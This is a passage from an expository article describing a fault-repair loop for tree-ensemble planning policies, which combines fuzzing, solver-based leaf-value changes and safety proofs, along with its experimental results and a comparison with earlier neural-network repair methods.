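A program can detect conflicts of this kind before it calls the solver. Other conflicts involve states that don't share all their leaves. For instance, if each tree tests a single switch, no leaf values can make the vehicle brake exactly when two switches are in the same position, even though all four combinations reach different sets of leaves. For these conflicts, the solver returns a set of conditions that can't all hold but could if any one were dropped. The program then learns a tree that gives each state in these conditions its own leaf, and calls the solver again. Each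 new tree permanently resolves its conflict, and a finite list of faults has only finitely many possible conflicts, so the process ends with a solution.

### The debugging loop

A repair can expose new faults, as the one in Tree 3 showed, so Cascioli and colleagues repeat the process:

1. Use fuzzing to find unsafe runs.
2. Find the faults in those runs and add them to the list.
3. Change the leaf values so that every fault on the list is corrected.
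4. When fuzzing finds no new faults, try to prove that the policy is safe. If the proof fails because of an unsafe run, look for faults in that run and continue.

If there are finitely many states and a safe policy exists for all start states, the loop always ends with a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory. Each round permanently corrects the faults on the list, and only finitely many decisions can be faults. The list can't rule out every action in a state, because a fault is by definition a decision in a state where a safe action exists.

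If some start states are unsafe, the guarantee doesn't hold. The proof attempt may then return a run that was bound to fail from the start and contains no fault to repair. The program then stops, because the next attempt could return the same run.

### How well the repairs worked

Cascioli and colleagues presented the repair method in November 2025 at the *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning (RIPL)* (2025), part of the automated planning conference ICAPS. The list of accepted papers from ICAPS (2026) includes Schmalz and Jain's paper but not the one on repair, so the repair results come from a workshop paper.

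The experiments covered 13 kinds of task, most of them in several versions. For each one, XGBoost trained 20 trees with a maximum depth of 5 to imitate a neural teacher, using 1,000 of the teacher's runs. The loop looked for faults in runs from 10,000 random start states, and the researchers evaluated the repaired policy on another 10,000. Three Beluga and two Blocksworld policies had fewer than 10,000 possible start states, so the researchers used all of those states for both the search and the evaluation.

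This selection shows both successes and drawbacks. The unsafe-start columns give the percentage of start states from which the policy can fail, and the goal columns give the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

| Task | Faults corrected | Unsafe starts before | Unsafe starts after leaf repair | Unsafe starts with penalty trees | Goal before | Goal after leaf repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
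| Beluga, 4 jigs (part carriers) | 203 | 100 | 0 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 100 |
| One-way line, large | 11,349 | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 |
| Follow Car | 2,224 | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 |
| Two-way line, icy, small | 989 | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Blocksworld, first policy | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Blocksworld, second policy | 15 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 |
| Transport | 26 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

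In the line tasks, a truck picks up and delivers packages along a road and must not drive past either end. On icy roads, accelerating and slowing down can fail.

Cascioli and colleagues give results after repair for 19 of the 21 policies they list. The share of unsafe starts fell for 18 of these. It could not fall for the other, an icy one-way line where every policy is unsafe from every start, but the truck there reached its goal slightly more often after repair. Six policies ended with a proof of safety. For another 12, the proof attempt ran out of time or memory. A result of 0% covers only the tested start states, and rounding could hide up to four unsafe ones in 10,000, so it does not prove that a policy is safe.

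Only the Beluga policies needed extra trees. The policy with 4 jigs needed 3, and the one with 5 jigs needed 19, which almost doubled its size. The solver took 45 hours on the 5-jig policy. In the other tasks where repair succeeded, it took a few seconds at most.

Comparing leaf repair with penalty trees shows how far the leaf repairs generalise. Both methods corrected exactly the same faults, so any difference between them in unsafe starts comes from changes in other states. On the large one-way line, where the evaluation used new start states, leaf repair left 1.2% of starts unsafe and penalty trees left 95.3%. But the researchers collected the faults while running the loop with leaf repair. A loop with penalty trees would have gone on to find and correct the faults that remained, so the 95.3% is not the best that penalty trees could do. That loop would still need at least one tree per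 fault, and so possibly thousands of trees.

### What the repairs cost

For 16 of the 19 policies, the share of runs that reached the goal stayed the same or rose, as expected, since a run that ends in failure can't reach the goal. Cascioli and colleagues describe Blocksworld as the only exception, because the repaired policies there started to loop. A policy that loops forever is safe, and the repair does not reward reaching the goal.

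The first Blocksworld policy had one known fault. A single penalty tree made every start safe and kept the share of runs that reached the goal at 92.8%, while leaf repair lowered it to 77.7%. Leaf repair did harm here because it also changed decisions in other states, where there was nothing to correct. When a policy has few faults, a penalty tree may well be the better choice.

The icy two-way line in the table is another, smaller exception. Without proof attempts, the loop left 29.3% of starts unsafe, and 20.4% of runs reached the goal. With proof attempts, the program found unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed and repaired the policy until it could prove the policy safe, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell to 13.8%. In every other task, fuzzing alone lowered the share of unsafe starts just as much as fuzzing with proof attempts.

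The same kind of program could also protect good decisions by requiring the current action to keep the highest score in each state on a list, much as Emine and colleagues do when they shrink an ensemble. This would add more linear conditions and probably more trees, since some states, such as (10, 2) and (8, 3), share all their leaves. Cascioli and colleagues did not try this. Repair would still not turn a bad policy into a good one. For example, the Transport policy never reached its goal before or after the repair.

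The remaining two of the 21 policies have no results after repair, because the loop ran out of time or memory. For Beluga with 6 jigs, the loop had collected 6,196 faults when the solver exceeded its three-hour limit in the third round of repair. For the large icy one-way line, fault analysis ran out of memory before finding any faults. The loop used the existing tools for fault analysis, and Schmalz and Jain tested iPI only on neural policies, so we don't know whether iPI would help here.

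### Repairing a neural network instead

Most earlier work on repair concerns neural networks. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) pairs a network with a safety controller that overrides dangerous actions. In its simplest version, the network then trains on the combined behaviour of the two, so that the controller intervenes less often. Such training reduces mistakes on average but isn't guaranteed to fix any particular one. Retraining a tree ensemble with a penalty for faults would have the same weakness.

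*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes a loop closer to the one for tree ensembles. It alternates between finding start states from which the policy fails and changing the policy to remove those failures. If a verifier does the searching and the loop ends, the policy is safe, but the loop is not guaranteed to end in general. The loop for tree ensembles is guaranteed to end, but only for finitely many states and only if a safe policy exists.

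*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* uses fuzzing to find examples of safe behaviour and trains the network on them. Cascioli and colleagues write that earlier work on repairing models did not include fuzzing, but this paper is at least one exception.

The main advantage of trees is that the scores are linear in the leaf values. In a network, the weights of different layers multiply each other, and changing them can also switch units on or off, so exact conditions on the scores are much harder to solve. The conditions become linear for a network too if only the last layer may change. But changing a last-layer weight can alter decisions in large and scattered parts of the state space, while changing a leaf value affects only one box.

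Cascioli and colleagues did not repair the neural networks that their ensembles were trained to imitate, so their experiments don't show whether repairing the networks would have reduced the policies' performance more or less than repairing the ensembles did.
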